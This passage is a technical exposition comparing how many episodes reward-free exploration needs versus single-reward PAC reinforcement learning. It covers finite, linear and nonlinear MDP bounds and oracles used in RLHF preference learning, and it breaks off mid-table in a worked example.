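A reward-free guarantee immediately implies a PAC guarantee. Given a reward r, the learner can run the reward-free exploration phase without using r, and then plan for r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the data are enough to find an ε-optimal policy for every reward function, including r. So any theorem that assumes a PAC oracle also holds with a reward-free oracle that has the same ε and δ.

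If the learner receives r as a complete function, the argument is finished. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it may instead see only noisy rewards at the states it visits, and it then has to estimate r as well. Jin and colleagues remark that this usually adds little to the problem. Zhang and colleagues support this with a count for a single task, in which the reward adds about SA unknown numbers, compared with about S²A for the transitions.

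### Turning a PAC oracle into a reward-free oracle

The hallway example rules out using a single PAC run as a reward-free oracle, but in a finite environment such an oracle can always be built from many PAC runs, with rewards chosen for the purpose. Jin and colleagues do this with EULER. Their construction also works with a generic PAC oracle, though they don't calculate how many samples that would take. The calculation below gets this number by putting the standard single-reward bound into their argument.

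As before, the learner makes one call for each state s and step h, with the indicator reward for being in s at step h, so the best achievable value is the reaching probability λ. For significant states, λ is at least η = ε/(2SH²). So ask the oracle for accuracy

ε′ = η/2 = ε/(4SH²).

The policy it returns reaches s at step h with probability at least λ − η/2, which is at least λ/2. EULER's policies do the same on average. The learner then edits and mixes the policies and collects data exactly as in Jin and colleagues' algorithm.

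The dataset therefore has the same coverage as theirs, and the rest of their proof applies unchanged. On the order of H⁵S²A/ε² recorded episodes are enough to plan for every reward. Allowing each call to fail with probability at most δ/(2SH) uses half of δ in total and changes only logarithmic factors.

What remains is the cost of the calls. For one given reward, the best possible number of episodes is of order H³SA/ε² when transition probabilities may differ between steps. With ε′ in place of ε, the SH calls together take an order of

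SH × H³SA/ε′² = 16·S⁴AH⁸/ε²

episodes. This exceeds the H⁵S²A/ε² episodes of recorded data and so determines the total. Jin and colleagues' total also contains S⁴, but only in the term S⁴AH⁷/ε. In their bound the coefficient of 1/ε² grows as S², and with a generic oracle it grows as S⁴. Apart from constants and logarithms, replacing EULER with a generic PAC oracle multiplies the cost of learning to reach the states by H/ε.

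For 20 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formula without the 16 gives 6.4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. A similar count gives about 8 million for one PAC call at the original accuracy. The construction is impractical, but it shows that the number of episodes stays polynomial, so if a PAC oracle exists for a finite environment, a reward-free oracle does too.

In small environments, then, a theorem can assume a reward-free oracle wherever a PAC oracle is possible, though the reward-free oracle needs more samples. But the construction calls the PAC oracle for every state at every step, so it can't be used when there are too many states to list.

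The construction also overstates how many more episodes a reward-free guarantee requires, because it starts afresh for each of the SH indicator rewards and demands very high accuracy each time. Algorithms designed for reward-free exploration, such as Ménard and colleagues' RF-Express, need on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, which is S times the single-reward figure. In the example, that is a factor of 20 instead of several hundred million.

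### Why the factor of S is unavoidable

Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this factor of S. Their lower bound is of order S²AH²/ε² episodes, and it holds even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. In such an environment, order SAH²/ε² episodes are enough for a single known reward. If the transitions can differ between steps, both bounds grow by a factor of H, so their ratio is still S.

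The proof begins with an environment in which every episode starts in the same state and each action leads to one of 2n end states, where the learner then stays. Each action slightly favours half of the end states, reaching each of those with probability (1 + ε)/(2n) and each of the others with probability (1 − ε)/(2n). The learner knows everything about the environment except which half each action favours.

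With one known reward, the learner only has to estimate the average reward of each action. This takes on the order of A/ε² tries in total, regardless of the number of end states n.

To do well on every reward, the learner has to know which half of the end states each action favours. With 20 end states, there are 184,756 ways to choose a half. For each action, the proof uses only M candidate halves, chosen so that any two classify 45% to 55% of the states the same way. Candidates this different are hard to confuse once the learner has enough data, and M can still grow exponentially in n.

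But a reward-free learner returns policies and not probabilities, so the proof has to extract the favoured halves from its policies. Take an action a, a candidate half for it, and a candidate half for some rival action. Define a reward that pays

- 1 in end states that belong to both halves,
- 2/3 in states that belong only to a's candidate half,
- 1/3 in states that belong only to the rival's, and
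- 0 in the remaining states.

If the candidate for a is correct, a beats every other action by more than ε/12, whichever rival half the reward includes. A policy within ε/24 of optimal must therefore choose a more than half the time. If the candidate for a is wrong, including the true half of some rival gives that rival a lead of more than ε/12, so a policy within ε/24 of optimal chooses a less than half the time. An observer can therefore work out which half each action favours by asking for policies under all these rewards. The number of rewards grows exponentially in n, but asking for these policies uses no additional episodes.

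Information theory supplies the bound. The favoured half changes each probability by only a factor of 1 ± ε, so one try of an action carries at most ε² units of information (nats) about it. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M possibilities from limited information, implies that the learner needs at least

( ½·log M − log 2 ) / ε²

tries of each action to succeed half the time. Since log M grows in proportion to n, the total over A actions is of order nA/ε². This is the converse of the calculation for the five-state environment, where the sufficient number of tries grew in proportion to the number of next states. Some growth of that kind turns out to be necessary.

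So far only one state has unknown transitions, and the bound has only one factor of S. To get the other, Jin and colleagues put n copies of this state at the bottom of a binary tree, all leading to the same 2n end states. The learner knows the tree and can steer to any copy. Each reward function now also gives a bonus of 1 for visiting one particular copy. Each copy's transitions favour half of the end states only slightly, so choosing a different copy could add at most a fraction of that bonus to later reward. A near-optimal policy therefore has to go to the copy with the bonus at least half the time, and then act well there.

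Any of the n copies may carry the bonus, so the learner must have studied them all, and each episode passes through only one. The learner therefore needs n times nA/ε² episodes, which is of order S²A/ε² because the tree has at most 4n states. The factor H² appears because the learner stays in its end state and collects the reward there at every remaining step. A small mistake at the bottom of the tree then loses about H times as much reward, so the learner has to estimate the halves H times more accurately, which takes H² times as many tries.

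The theorem requires at least two actions, S at least of order log A, H at least of order log S, and ε no larger than 1/4 or H/48. It covers learners that are allowed to fail half the time, including those that return policies that are randomised or depend on the whole history of the episode. The only strong assumption is the exponential number of rewards, and Jin and colleagues left open whether a shorter list, fixed in advance, would need fewer samples.

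A factor of S is easy to shrug off at 20 states, where the two formulas give 8 million and 160 million episodes. With 1,000 states, and the same four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, they give 4 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10¹¹. A simulator that runs a thousand episodes a second would get through the smaller number in under five days and the larger one in nearly 13 years. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, which differ between algorithms.)

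### A fixed list of rewards

Zhang and colleagues answered the question about shorter lists within months. Their task-agnostic setting has N tasks, each with its own reward function. The learner explores without any reward. It then receives, for each task, a sampled reward for every state and action it recorded, and must find a good policy for every task. Their example is a recommendation system that logs clicks and viewing time before anyone has decided how to weigh them.

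Their algorithm, UCBZero, is an existing learning algorithm run with the reward set to zero. For every state, action and step, it keeps a running estimate of the uncertainty that lies ahead, and it takes the action with the largest estimate. Each visit updates the estimate with a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits grows. The bonus depends only on that number and never on a reward, so the learner can explore in this way before any task exists. Zhang and colleagues show that with high probability the error on every task is at most this estimate. Driving the estimate down therefore takes care of all N tasks together, and an order of

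log(N) · H⁵SA/ε²

episodes is enough. The learner pays log N where a fully reward-free learner pays S. With N = 1, this also settles the case of a single reward that exists in advance but stays hidden during exploration. Its cost grows with S and not with S².

The list has to be fixed before the data arrive, because the proof bounds the probability of failure on each task and then adds the N bounds. Someone may choose a task from the list after seeing the data, but may not add a new one. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to infinitely many reward functions, provided the learner receives each one as a complete function. If two reward functions are nearly equal everywhere, a good policy for one is also good for the other, so a fine enough grid of reward functions can stand in for all of them. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, their grid has 300⁸⁰⁰ points. The bound stays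 finite because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 4,560. The resulting bound, H⁶S²A²/ε², is larger than Jin and colleagues' leading term by a factor of HA.

When the learner sees rewards only as samples, no bound can be independent of the number of tasks, N. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log(N)·H²SA/ε² using an environment whose transitions the learner already knows completely, so the dependence on N comes from estimating N reward functions, not from exploration. With more tasks, unlucky samples are more likely to make a bad action look good in at least one of them, and only more data can prevent this. The dependence on N disappears if the learner is given the reward functions in full, as the reward-free definition assumes.

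Preparing for only a short list of rewards does not always give a smaller bound, because UCBZero's bound has a factor of H⁵ where the best reward-free bound has H³. UCBZero's bound for N rewards is smaller only if the number of states, S, is greater than H² log N. With ten steps and 100 rewards, that means more than about 460 states. In a smaller environment, the reward-free bound is lower, even though it covers every possible reward.

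*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* removes the extra factor of H². On the order of H³SA/ε² episodes are enough for any list of rewards that is polynomially long in S, A and H and does not depend on the data. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound for learning with a single reward known from the start. For arbitrary rewards, including adversarial ones, the bound rises to H³S²A/ε² with the same exploration scheme and planning method. The extra factor of S comes entirely from extending the guarantee from a fixed list to all rewards.

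That comparison holds only for very small ε. The algorithm first runs preliminary episodes to learn how often different policies visit each state. Its main dataset contains more episodes than this preliminary phase only when ε is below about 1/(H⁴S³A³), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 states, four actions and ten steps, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, on a scale where an episode can earn up to 10. So on this theorem alone, waiting for the reward requires essentially no extra episodes only at accuracies that nobody would need in practice.

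### Rewards built from a few known features

A fixed list suits someone who knows the candidate rewards in advance, but in many problems the candidates form a continuous family. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how much they value a steady ride or fast acceleration. The car's developers can define a score for each objective in advance, but they don't know how much weight each passenger will give to each score.

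Formally, there are d known reward functions, and the reward that counts is their weighted sum. In the terms used for linear rewards, the d scores are the features and the weights are θ. (Wu and colleagues call the weights a "preference vector", but nobody in their setting compares trajectories.) The learner explores without the weights and must then find a good policy for any weights it receives. They prove that an order of

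min(d, S) · H³SA/ε²

episodes is enough, and that every algorithm needs at least an order of min(d, S)·H²SA/ε². Both results assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step. The bounds differ by one factor of H and agree on d, S, A and ε, up to logarithms.

The number of features replaces the number of states for the same reason that log N replaced it for a list. If d weights determine the reward, a fine grid of weights can represent every value function that a later reward could produce. The number of points in the grid is exponential in d, so its logarithm is proportional to d. Once d exceeds S, preparing for every reward requires no more data, so the minimum in the formula is S.

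Unlike the bounds for a fixed list, this one holds even if someone chooses the weights after seeing the data. Wu and colleagues set the exploration bonus, which contains the factor min(d, S), high enough that with high probability the learner's value estimates are not too low under any weights.

The table compares the bounds for 1,000 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, with 100 rewards on the list and ten features. The values omit constants and all logarithms except log N.

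| Rewards the data must serve | Order of the number of episodes | Formula evaluated | Choice of reward after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known while exploring | H³SA/ε² | 4 × 10⁸ | No |
| N on a fixed list, UCBZero | log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | Only from the list |
| Polynomially many on a fixed list, very small ε | H³SA/ε² | Not valid at this ε | Only from the list |
| All weighted sums of d known features | min(d, S)·H³SA/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ | Any weights |
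| All | H³S²A/ε² | 4 × 10¹¹ | Any reward |

### Why linear rewards are the case that matters for RLHF

If the features of a trajectory are sums of the features of its steps, the linear rewards in RLHF theorems belong to the family that Wu and colleagues study. In RLHF, though, the learner plans for an estimate of θ rather than θ itself.

That estimate depends on the data, because people compared trajectories that the learner had collected. A chance pattern in the dataset can therefore influence both the estimated reward and the estimated transitions. A guarantee for each fixed reward doesn't cover this case, as the example with 1,000 end states shows. But the data only need to support every θ, not every possible reward, because the estimate is always a weighted sum of the same d features, whatever answers people give.

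A full reward-free oracle is therefore a stronger assumption than a theorem about linear rewards needs. In the example with 1,000 states and ten features, supporting every θ takes ten times as many episodes as a single known reward, while supporting every reward function takes a thousand times as many. The saving depends on having few features. If there is one feature for each state-action pair, then d = SA, the minimum is S, and the saving disappears. Wu and colleagues' result doesn't cover features of a whole trajectory that don't break down into steps, such as whether the learner ever returned to its starting point, unless the state is enlarged to track them.

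A learner could also avoid the dependence, for example by using one batch of episodes to produce trajectories for people to compare and a separate batch for planning. The estimated reward would then be independent of the planning data, so a guarantee for each fixed reward would be enough. This stops working if the learner uses the planning data to decide which trajectories to show.

Calling a PAC oracle after collecting the labels has the same effect. The reward estimate is fixed by then, and the oracle collects new episodes for it, so the weaker PAC guarantee is enough, without any factor of d or S. But those episodes are collected only for that estimate, so the learner has to call the oracle again when new labels change the estimate.

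## How the gap changes in large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are no use when states are images, for example. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10³⁰. With four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formula for one known reward gives 5 × 10³⁵ episodes, and the reward-free formula gives 6 × 10⁶⁵. Better algorithms can't make either number practical, because the lower bounds also grow with S. A learner in such an environment almost never sees the same state twice, so the visit counts that RF-UCRL and RF-Express rely on rarely exceed one.

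Learning in a large state space requires an assumption that experience in some states is informative about others. Theorists have proposed many such assumptions, and the gap between the reward-free and PAC guarantees disappears under some and becomes exponential under others.

### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the learner knows a vector φ(s, a) of d features for every state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in those features:

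P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩.

The vectors μ_h(s′) are unknown and may differ between steps. For example, suppose there are d unknown distributions over next states, and φ(s, a) lists the probabilities with which action a in state s draws from each. There may be infinitely many states, but the learner only has to find out about d distributions. Rewards must be linear in the same features. (Zhan and colleagues have a version of their preference-learning algorithm for this setting.)

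Whatever value function V the learner assigns to the next state, its expected value is then also linear in the features:

Σ P_h(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where w = Σ μ_h(s′)·V(s′).

So the learner can estimate it by least-squares regression on d features, without counting visits to individual states.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to explore without a reward. For each step h, their learner keeps a matrix Λ, the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs it has visited at that step. Its uncertainty about a pair is

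u_h(s, a) = min{ β·√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H },

where β is of order dH, up to logarithms. In a finite MDP with one feature per pair, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of visits. With shared features, u also shrinks for pairs the learner has never tried, provided it has tried others with similar features.

Before each episode, the learner sets the reward to u/H, which lies between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step, using regression to predict the value of the next state. It adds the reward u/H to each prediction, plus u itself so that its estimates err on the high side. It then runs the policy with the highest estimated value and updates Λ. The reward is largest where the learner's uncertainty is greatest, and it shrinks as the learner gathers data. When a real reward arrives, the learner repeats the backward calculation with that reward in place of u/H.

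The proof that this works for every linear reward is short. Up to a constant, the loss of the planned policy is at most the total u that the policy meets in an episode. This can't exceed H times the best value that any policy achieves under the reward u/H, which is the very reward the learner has been chasing. Since u only shrinks as data accumulate, the best value under the final u/H is no higher than the average over the K exploration episodes. Wang, Du and colleagues show that this average is of order √(d³H⁴/K). Multiplying by H and setting the result equal to ε gives a K of order

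d³H⁶/ε²,

up to logarithms. Neither S nor A appears in it.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removes one factor of d. Its algorithm groups feature vectors by how hard they are to reach. No policy reaches group i with probability above 2^(1−i), and the learner tolerates uncertainty proportional to 2^i in that group, so each group adds about the same amount to the loss. This grouping refines the single threshold of significance used by Jin and colleagues.

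The saving in d comes from collecting a separate batch of data for each step. The value estimate for the next step then doesn't depend on the batch used in the regression, which allows a β of order √d·H instead of dH. The number of episodes grows with β², so it falls by a factor of d, to an order of

d²H⁵/ε² + d^(9/2)H⁶/ε.

Here too the "lower-order" term is often the larger one. With ten features and ten steps, the first term dominates only when ε is below about 0.0003. At ε = 0.1 the whole formula gives 3.2 × 10¹¹, which is more than the 10¹¹ from the older bound. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

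The claim in the title also requires a lower bound for the easier task, in which the learner knows its one reward from the start. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this task needs on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes. Their proof starts from a game in which the learner picks a point x on the unit sphere in d dimensions and sees a coin flip that comes up heads with probability 1/2 + ⟨θ, x⟩, for an unknown θ. Finding a nearly best point takes on the order of d²/ε² flips. They then build this game into a linear MDP with a known reward. The number of episodes therefore scales as d² whether or not the learner knows the reward.

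The bounds therefore differ by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 when there are ten steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues say their claim holds only up to factors of H, and they conjecture that both bounds can be improved until they meet.

Knowing the reward can still help in a linear MDP. The result compares worst cases, where the two tasks need the same amount of data because the known-reward task is harder than it is in finite MDPs. A finite MDP with 20 states and four actions is a linear MDP with d = 80, so d² is 6,400. Bounds designed for finite MDPs replace this factor with 1,600 for all rewards and 80 for one known reward, so someone who knows that the environment is finite still gains from knowing the reward.

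In RLHF, features that make the transitions linear may not make people's preferences linear. Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their algorithm needs little change to handle nonlinear rewards, as long as the learner can look up the reward of any state and action.

### When only the optimal values are linear

Features that describe the transitions may be hard to find. A weaker assumption concerns only Q*_h(s, a), the most reward that the learner can expect to collect from step h onwards if it takes action a in state s. It requires

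Q*_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w_h⟩

for some unknown weights w_h, and places no condition on the transitions themselves. Wang, Du and colleagues prove that reward-free learning can then take on the order of 2^H episodes, even if nothing in the environment is random and the number of features is only polynomial in H.

The hard environment is a binary tree. The learner knows the tree and chooses left or right at each step. The bottom level has 2^(H−2) state-action pairs. One of them leads to a special state, s⁺, and the rest lead to a dead end. In s⁺, only one of the two actions leads to a prize.

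The feature vectors in the tree have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, with inner products of at most 0.01. A space whose dimension is polynomial in H can contain exponentially many such vectors. If w_h is half the feature vector of the correct choice at step h, then Q* is 0.5 along the path to the prize and at most 0.01 in absolute value elsewhere. The reward for each state-action pair is set to its Q* minus the best Q* at the next state, so the optimal values are exactly linear in the features.

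A learner without the reward can only try the combinations one by one. After 2^H/100 episodes, which is about 11 trillion for H = 50 steps, it has tried at most 4% of them. The reward function it then receives may reveal the path to s⁺, but this function is the same whichever action in s⁺ is the right one. A learner that has never reached s⁺ therefore lacks one bit of information about the environment, so it has to guess the action and misses the reward half the time.

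A learner that had the reward while exploring could follow the path to s⁺ and try both actions in two episodes. This count isn't in the paper, and it assumes feature vectors typical enough for the small rewards elsewhere in the tree to reveal the path. Wang, Du and colleagues cite a 2013 algorithm by Wen and Van Roy that needs only polynomially many episodes for one known reward when the optimal values are linear and nothing is random. Reward-free learning in deterministic environments can therefore be exponentially harder than learning with a known reward.

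This comparison no longer holds when transitions are random. In 2020 it was not known whether linear optimal values were enough for efficient learning with one known reward. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, and then Wang, Wang and Kakade, proved exponential lower bounds in 2021, showing that they are not. Without further assumptions, learning with a known reward and reward-free exploration can both require exponentially many samples.

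Wang, Du and colleagues show that, in the deterministic case, reward-free learning takes only polynomially many samples if a simulator can start from any state. In the tree, a single query at s⁺ is enough. The linear MDP assumption excludes the tree, at least for typical features. The assumption would require a vector μ(s⁺) whose inner product is 1 with one of the 2^(H−2) feature vectors and 0 with all the others. No such vector exists if the others span the feature space.

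### Nonlinear value functions

Reinforcement learning in practice often uses neural networks, whose value estimates aren't linear in any fixed features. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, allow any class F of candidate value functions. Their algorithm, RFOlive, tests whether a candidate f is consistent from one step to the next. For a reward r, it averages the Bellman error

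f_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − max_b f_{h+1}(s′, b)

over the transitions that some policy generates. The true optimal values have an average error of zero under every policy.

RFOlive sets the reward to zero while exploring. Every policy then has a value of zero, so any candidate value function that predicts a positive value must be inconsistent at some step. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy recommended by the remaining candidate with the highest prediction. If the average error is large at some step, the algorithm collects and saves more data there, then discards every candidate whose average error on those data is large. Otherwise, exploration ends. Once a reward is given, the algorithm uses it to repeat the same test for every candidate on every saved dataset, then follows the policy of the remaining candidate with the highest prediction.

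These datasets are enough because each bad candidate for the new reward has a counterpart in the exploration phase, which tests differences between members of F. The counterpart is a difference that predicts a large positive value and has the same average errors under zero reward as the bad candidate has under the new reward. Exploration must have discarded this difference, and the dataset used to discard it also rules out the bad candidate. The data therefore only have to rule out wrong value functions, not reach every state or feature direction, so RFOlive doesn't need the assumption in earlier work that every direction is reachable with reasonable probability.

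The number of episodes is of order

(H⁷·d_F + H⁵·d_R)·D²/ε²,

where d_F and d_R measure the complexity of the value and reward classes. D is the Bellman–eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each can reveal an error that all the earlier ones missed. The same paper's bound for OLIVE, the known-reward algorithm that RFOlive adapts, works out at H⁵·d_F·D²/ε². If D is similar in the two cases, and the reward class is not too complex, going without the reward multiplies the bound by about H².

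RFOlive also needs a stronger assumption about F. For a single known reward and a low D, F only needs to contain the optimal values, a condition called realizability. RFOlive also requires completeness, which means that if the learner takes any function in F and computes exactly what it implies for the previous step, the result is also in F. This condition is hard to meet by enlarging F, because F must then also contain the result for each added function. Chen, Modi and colleagues give an example in which RFOlive fails without completeness, and they conjecture that no reward-free algorithm can succeed with realizability alone.

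Some problems are intractable whether or not the learner knows the reward. Chen, Modi and colleagues consider environments in which linear functions of the right features satisfy completeness, but the learner has to find those features in a list of candidates. They prove that the number of episodes must grow either exponentially with H or polynomially with the length of the list, whereas in a tractable problem it would grow only with the logarithm of that length. This holds even when there is a single reward, the learner knows it, and a simulator can start from any state.

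| Assumption | One known reward | All rewards in the class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² | Factor of S |
| Linear MDP | At least d²H²/ε² | d²H⁵/ε² for small ε | None in d, at most H³ |
| Linear optimal values, nothing random | Polynomial | At least 2^H | Exponential |
| Realizability, low D | Polynomial | Open in 2022 | Open in 2022 |
| Realizability and completeness, low D | Polynomial | Polynomial | At most polynomial |
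| Linear completeness, unknown features | Intractable | Intractable | Neither is feasible |

### One coefficient for every setting

A different approach is to look for a single quantity that determines whether reward-free learning is possible at all. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, propose one for a learner that has a list 𝒫 of possible transition models, one of which is correct. Their reward-free decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game with four moves:

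1. The learner picks a distribution p_exp of policies to explore with.
2. An opponent picks a reward R.
3. The learner picks a distribution p_out of policies to return.
4. The opponent picks the true transition model P from the list.

The learner wants to minimise, and the opponent to maximise,

E[ V*(P, R) − V(π, P, R) ] − γ·E[ D_H²(P(π′), P̄(π′)) ],

where π comes from p_out, π′ from p_exp and P̄ from the learner's current beliefs about the model. The first term is the loss of the returned policy. The second is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different the trajectories of π′ look under the two models, and γ > 0 sets its weight. The coefficient is small if every model that would make the learner perform badly is also one that its exploration would have told apart from its current beliefs.

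The accompanying algorithm solves this game before every episode, explores with p_exp and shifts its beliefs towards models that make the observed trajectory likely. After T episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss for every reward is at most

coefficient(γ) + 3γ·log(|𝒫|/δ)/T,

where |𝒫| is the number of models on the list and the coefficient is for the least favourable beliefs. If the coefficient is at most C/γ for some constant C, the best choice of γ gives a T of order C·log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε².

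There is also a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a model on the list under which the algorithm's expected worst-case loss is at least a constant times a local version of the coefficient. The local version includes only models within a distance of order γ/T of some reference model, which are hard to tell apart in T episodes. Chen, Mei and Bai therefore call the coefficient necessary and sufficient for efficient reward-free learning, although the upper and lower bounds don't match.

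The order of the moves shows what a known reward is worth. If the learner knows R from the start, the opponent's first move comes before the learner picks p_exp, and nothing else in the game changes. Moving second can only help the learner, so the coefficient for all rewards is never smaller than the coefficient for any one of them. In the hallway example, a learner that knows r₁ can spend all its exploration on the left-hand room. (This comparison follows from the definition but isn't a theorem in the paper.)

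The resulting bounds are too coarse to measure the gap in a finite MDP. The algorithm's bound there is on the order of S³A²H³/ε² episodes when the total reward per episode is at most 1, although the best possible dependence on S and A is S²A. The factor log|𝒫| reflects the episodes needed to identify the whole transition model. The general PAC bound in the same paper contains a similar factor, so it includes episodes for learning details of the transitions that a learner with one reward may not need.

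The bounds are more competitive in low-rank MDPs, which are linear MDPs with unknown features. The reward-free bound grows linearly in d when the learner has a list of candidates for both φ and μ. RFOlive's bound grows as d³, but RFOlive needs a list only for φ.

### Which computations the learner must be able to do

The two algorithms for linear MDPs are also computationally efficient when there are finitely many actions, since they mostly solve least-squares problems. RFOlive has to search all surviving candidates for the most optimistic one, and Chen, Modi and colleagues say it isn't computationally efficient in general. Chen, Mei and Bai leave open whether their algorithms are computationally efficient.

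A common response is to assume an optimisation oracle and count the calls to it. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) cuts the number of calls from at least one per episode to a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. The learner keeps a small sample of its data and recomputes its policy only when the sample changes. It is likely to add a new observation if two candidate functions agree on the existing sample but disagree on that observation. The technique also works for reward-free exploration, but it doesn't make any single call easier.

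*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) studies which oracle a learner needs in block MDPs. In a block MDP, the learner sees rich observations, such as images, each generated by one of a small number of hidden states. An unknown decoder from a known function class maps each observation back to its hidden state. The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, so the difficulty is computational.

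The comparison is between two regression problems. In one-context regression, the learner predicts a number from a single observation, and the correct answer depends only on the hidden state behind it. Estimating the value of a state is one example. In two-context regression, the answer depends on the hidden states behind a pair of observations. Predicting which action led from one image to the next is an example.

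Under a mild condition on the class of decoders, Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is both necessary and sufficient for reward-free learning in block MDPs. To prove sufficiency, they implement a simplified version of an existing exploration algorithm using two-context regression. To prove necessity, they turn a regression problem into a simulated environment, run a reward-free learner in it and assemble its exploration policies into a predictor, so any efficient reward-free learner yields an efficient method for two-context regression. One-context regression is also necessary, but earlier work showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that it isn't always sufficient.

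"Reward-free" has a slightly different meaning here. The learner must return a set of policies that reaches each hidden state with nearly the highest possible probability, which is the coverage that Jin and colleagues' first phase provides. Rohatgi and Foster note that finding a good policy for a given reward is straightforward from there, so two-context regression is sufficient for that task too. But their proof that it is necessary starts from a reward-free learner, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses a weaker oracle for one known reward. The finite-state construction from PAC calls can't directly rule one out either, because it needs a reward for being in a particular state, and here the learner can't see which hidden state it is in.

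One-context regression, a weaker oracle, is enough for reward-free learning in block MDPs if the learner can return to any observation it has already seen and try a different action, as it often can in a simulator. For low-rank MDPs, which generalize block MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression oracle is not enough, even with such resets.

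## Preference learning that assumes a reward-free oracle

REGIME, the preference-learning algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, calls a reward-free oracle once, before collecting any preferences, to get a model of the environment. It uses this model to choose which trajectories people should compare, and again to plan once they have answered. The estimated reward can therefore depend on chance errors in the model, so a guarantee for each fixed reward isn't enough.

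### An oracle that returns a model

The reward-free guarantee in the earlier sections concerns the policies a learner can compute. Zhan and colleagues instead ask for an accurate transition model P̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π under consideration and every step h must satisfy

E_π[ Σ |P̂_h(s′ | s, a) − P_h(s′ | s, a)| ] ≤ ε′,

where the sum runs over next states s′. The model's distribution over starting states must be equally accurate. The sum is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. The expectation is over the states and actions that π visits in the true environment, so errors at states that π almost never reaches again hardly matter.

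A model this accurate supports planning for every reward, by a simulation argument. How often π visits each state and action at step h may differ between the model and the environment, but the absolute differences add up to at most hε′. At the first step, this follows from the guarantee about starting states. If it holds at step h, the two distributions entering the next transition differ by at most hε′, and applying the same transition probabilities to both can't increase that gap. The model's errors in predicting the next state add at most ε′ on average, so the gap at step h + 1 is at most (h + 1)ε′.

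With rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of hε′ changes the expected reward at step h by at most hε′/2. Summed over an episode, the change is at most H(H + 1)ε′/4 for any policy and any reward, which is the uniform evaluation bound that reward-free planning requires. The value of a policy that is optimal in the model is then within twice this bound of the true optimum. For H = 10, that is 55ε′, so ε′ = 0.0018 suffices to find 0.1-optimal policies for every reward.

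In a finite environment, data with good coverage are enough to build such a model. (The following calculation isn't in the paper, which takes its episode count from Jin and colleagues.) After n visits to a state and action, the estimated probabilities of the S possible next states are off by a total of order √(S/n). A dataset of N episodes contains about N·μ(s, a, h) such visits, where μ is the visit probability in one episode of the dataset. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error that π meets at step h is at most of order

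√( (S/N) · Σ P_π(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ).

The sum over states and actions is at most SAH for the ideal covering policy that Ridel and Cohen start from, so on the order of S²AH/ε′² episodes are enough. Jin and colleagues bound each ratio by 2SAH, and a deterministic policy uses one action in each of S states, so the same calculation for their data gives S³ instead of S². States too rare to be significant add at most twice the probability of reaching them.

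### A wrong model can still support perfect planning

The converse fails. Suppose a coin toss starts each episode in state x or state y. Whatever the learner does, x leads to u and y leads to v. Now take a model in which x leads to v and y leads to u. It is completely wrong about both transitions, so its error is 2, the largest possible. But every policy still reaches u half the time and v half the time in the model, so the model gives the right value for every policy under every reward that depends on the current state and action. A learner could use it to plan perfectly. (This example isn't from the paper either.)

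The error would matter if the reward depended on the whole trajectory, for example if it were given only for visiting v after x. REGIME's theorem excludes such rewards by assuming that the reward is linear in known features at each step, so a policy's expected reward depends only on how often it visits each state and action.

In a finite environment, a learner can still turn a reward-free oracle that returns only policies into one that returns a model. The construction from PAC calls also works here and again requires a list of all states.

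Zhan and colleagues also cite constructions of their oracle for low-rank MDPs, where the learner doesn't know the features that make the transitions linear.

### Choosing what people compare

Once it has the model, REGIME can calculate the expected features φ̂(π) of any policy without running it. It uses them to choose N pairs of policies. It starts with a matrix Σ equal to λ times the identity, and in each round it picks the pair that maximises

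‖φ̂(π₀) − φ̂(π₁)‖²_{Σ⁻¹} = (φ̂(π₀) − φ̂(π₁))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̂(π₀) − φ̂(π₁)).

It then adds the outer product of this difference with itself to Σ, which lowers the score of similar differences in later rounds.

Take three policies with two features each: π₁ = (0, 0), π₂ = (2, 0) and π₃ = (0, 1). Set λ = 1, which is smaller than the theorem allows but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Pair | Difference in features | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
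|---|---|---|---|
| π₂ and π₃ | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.83 |
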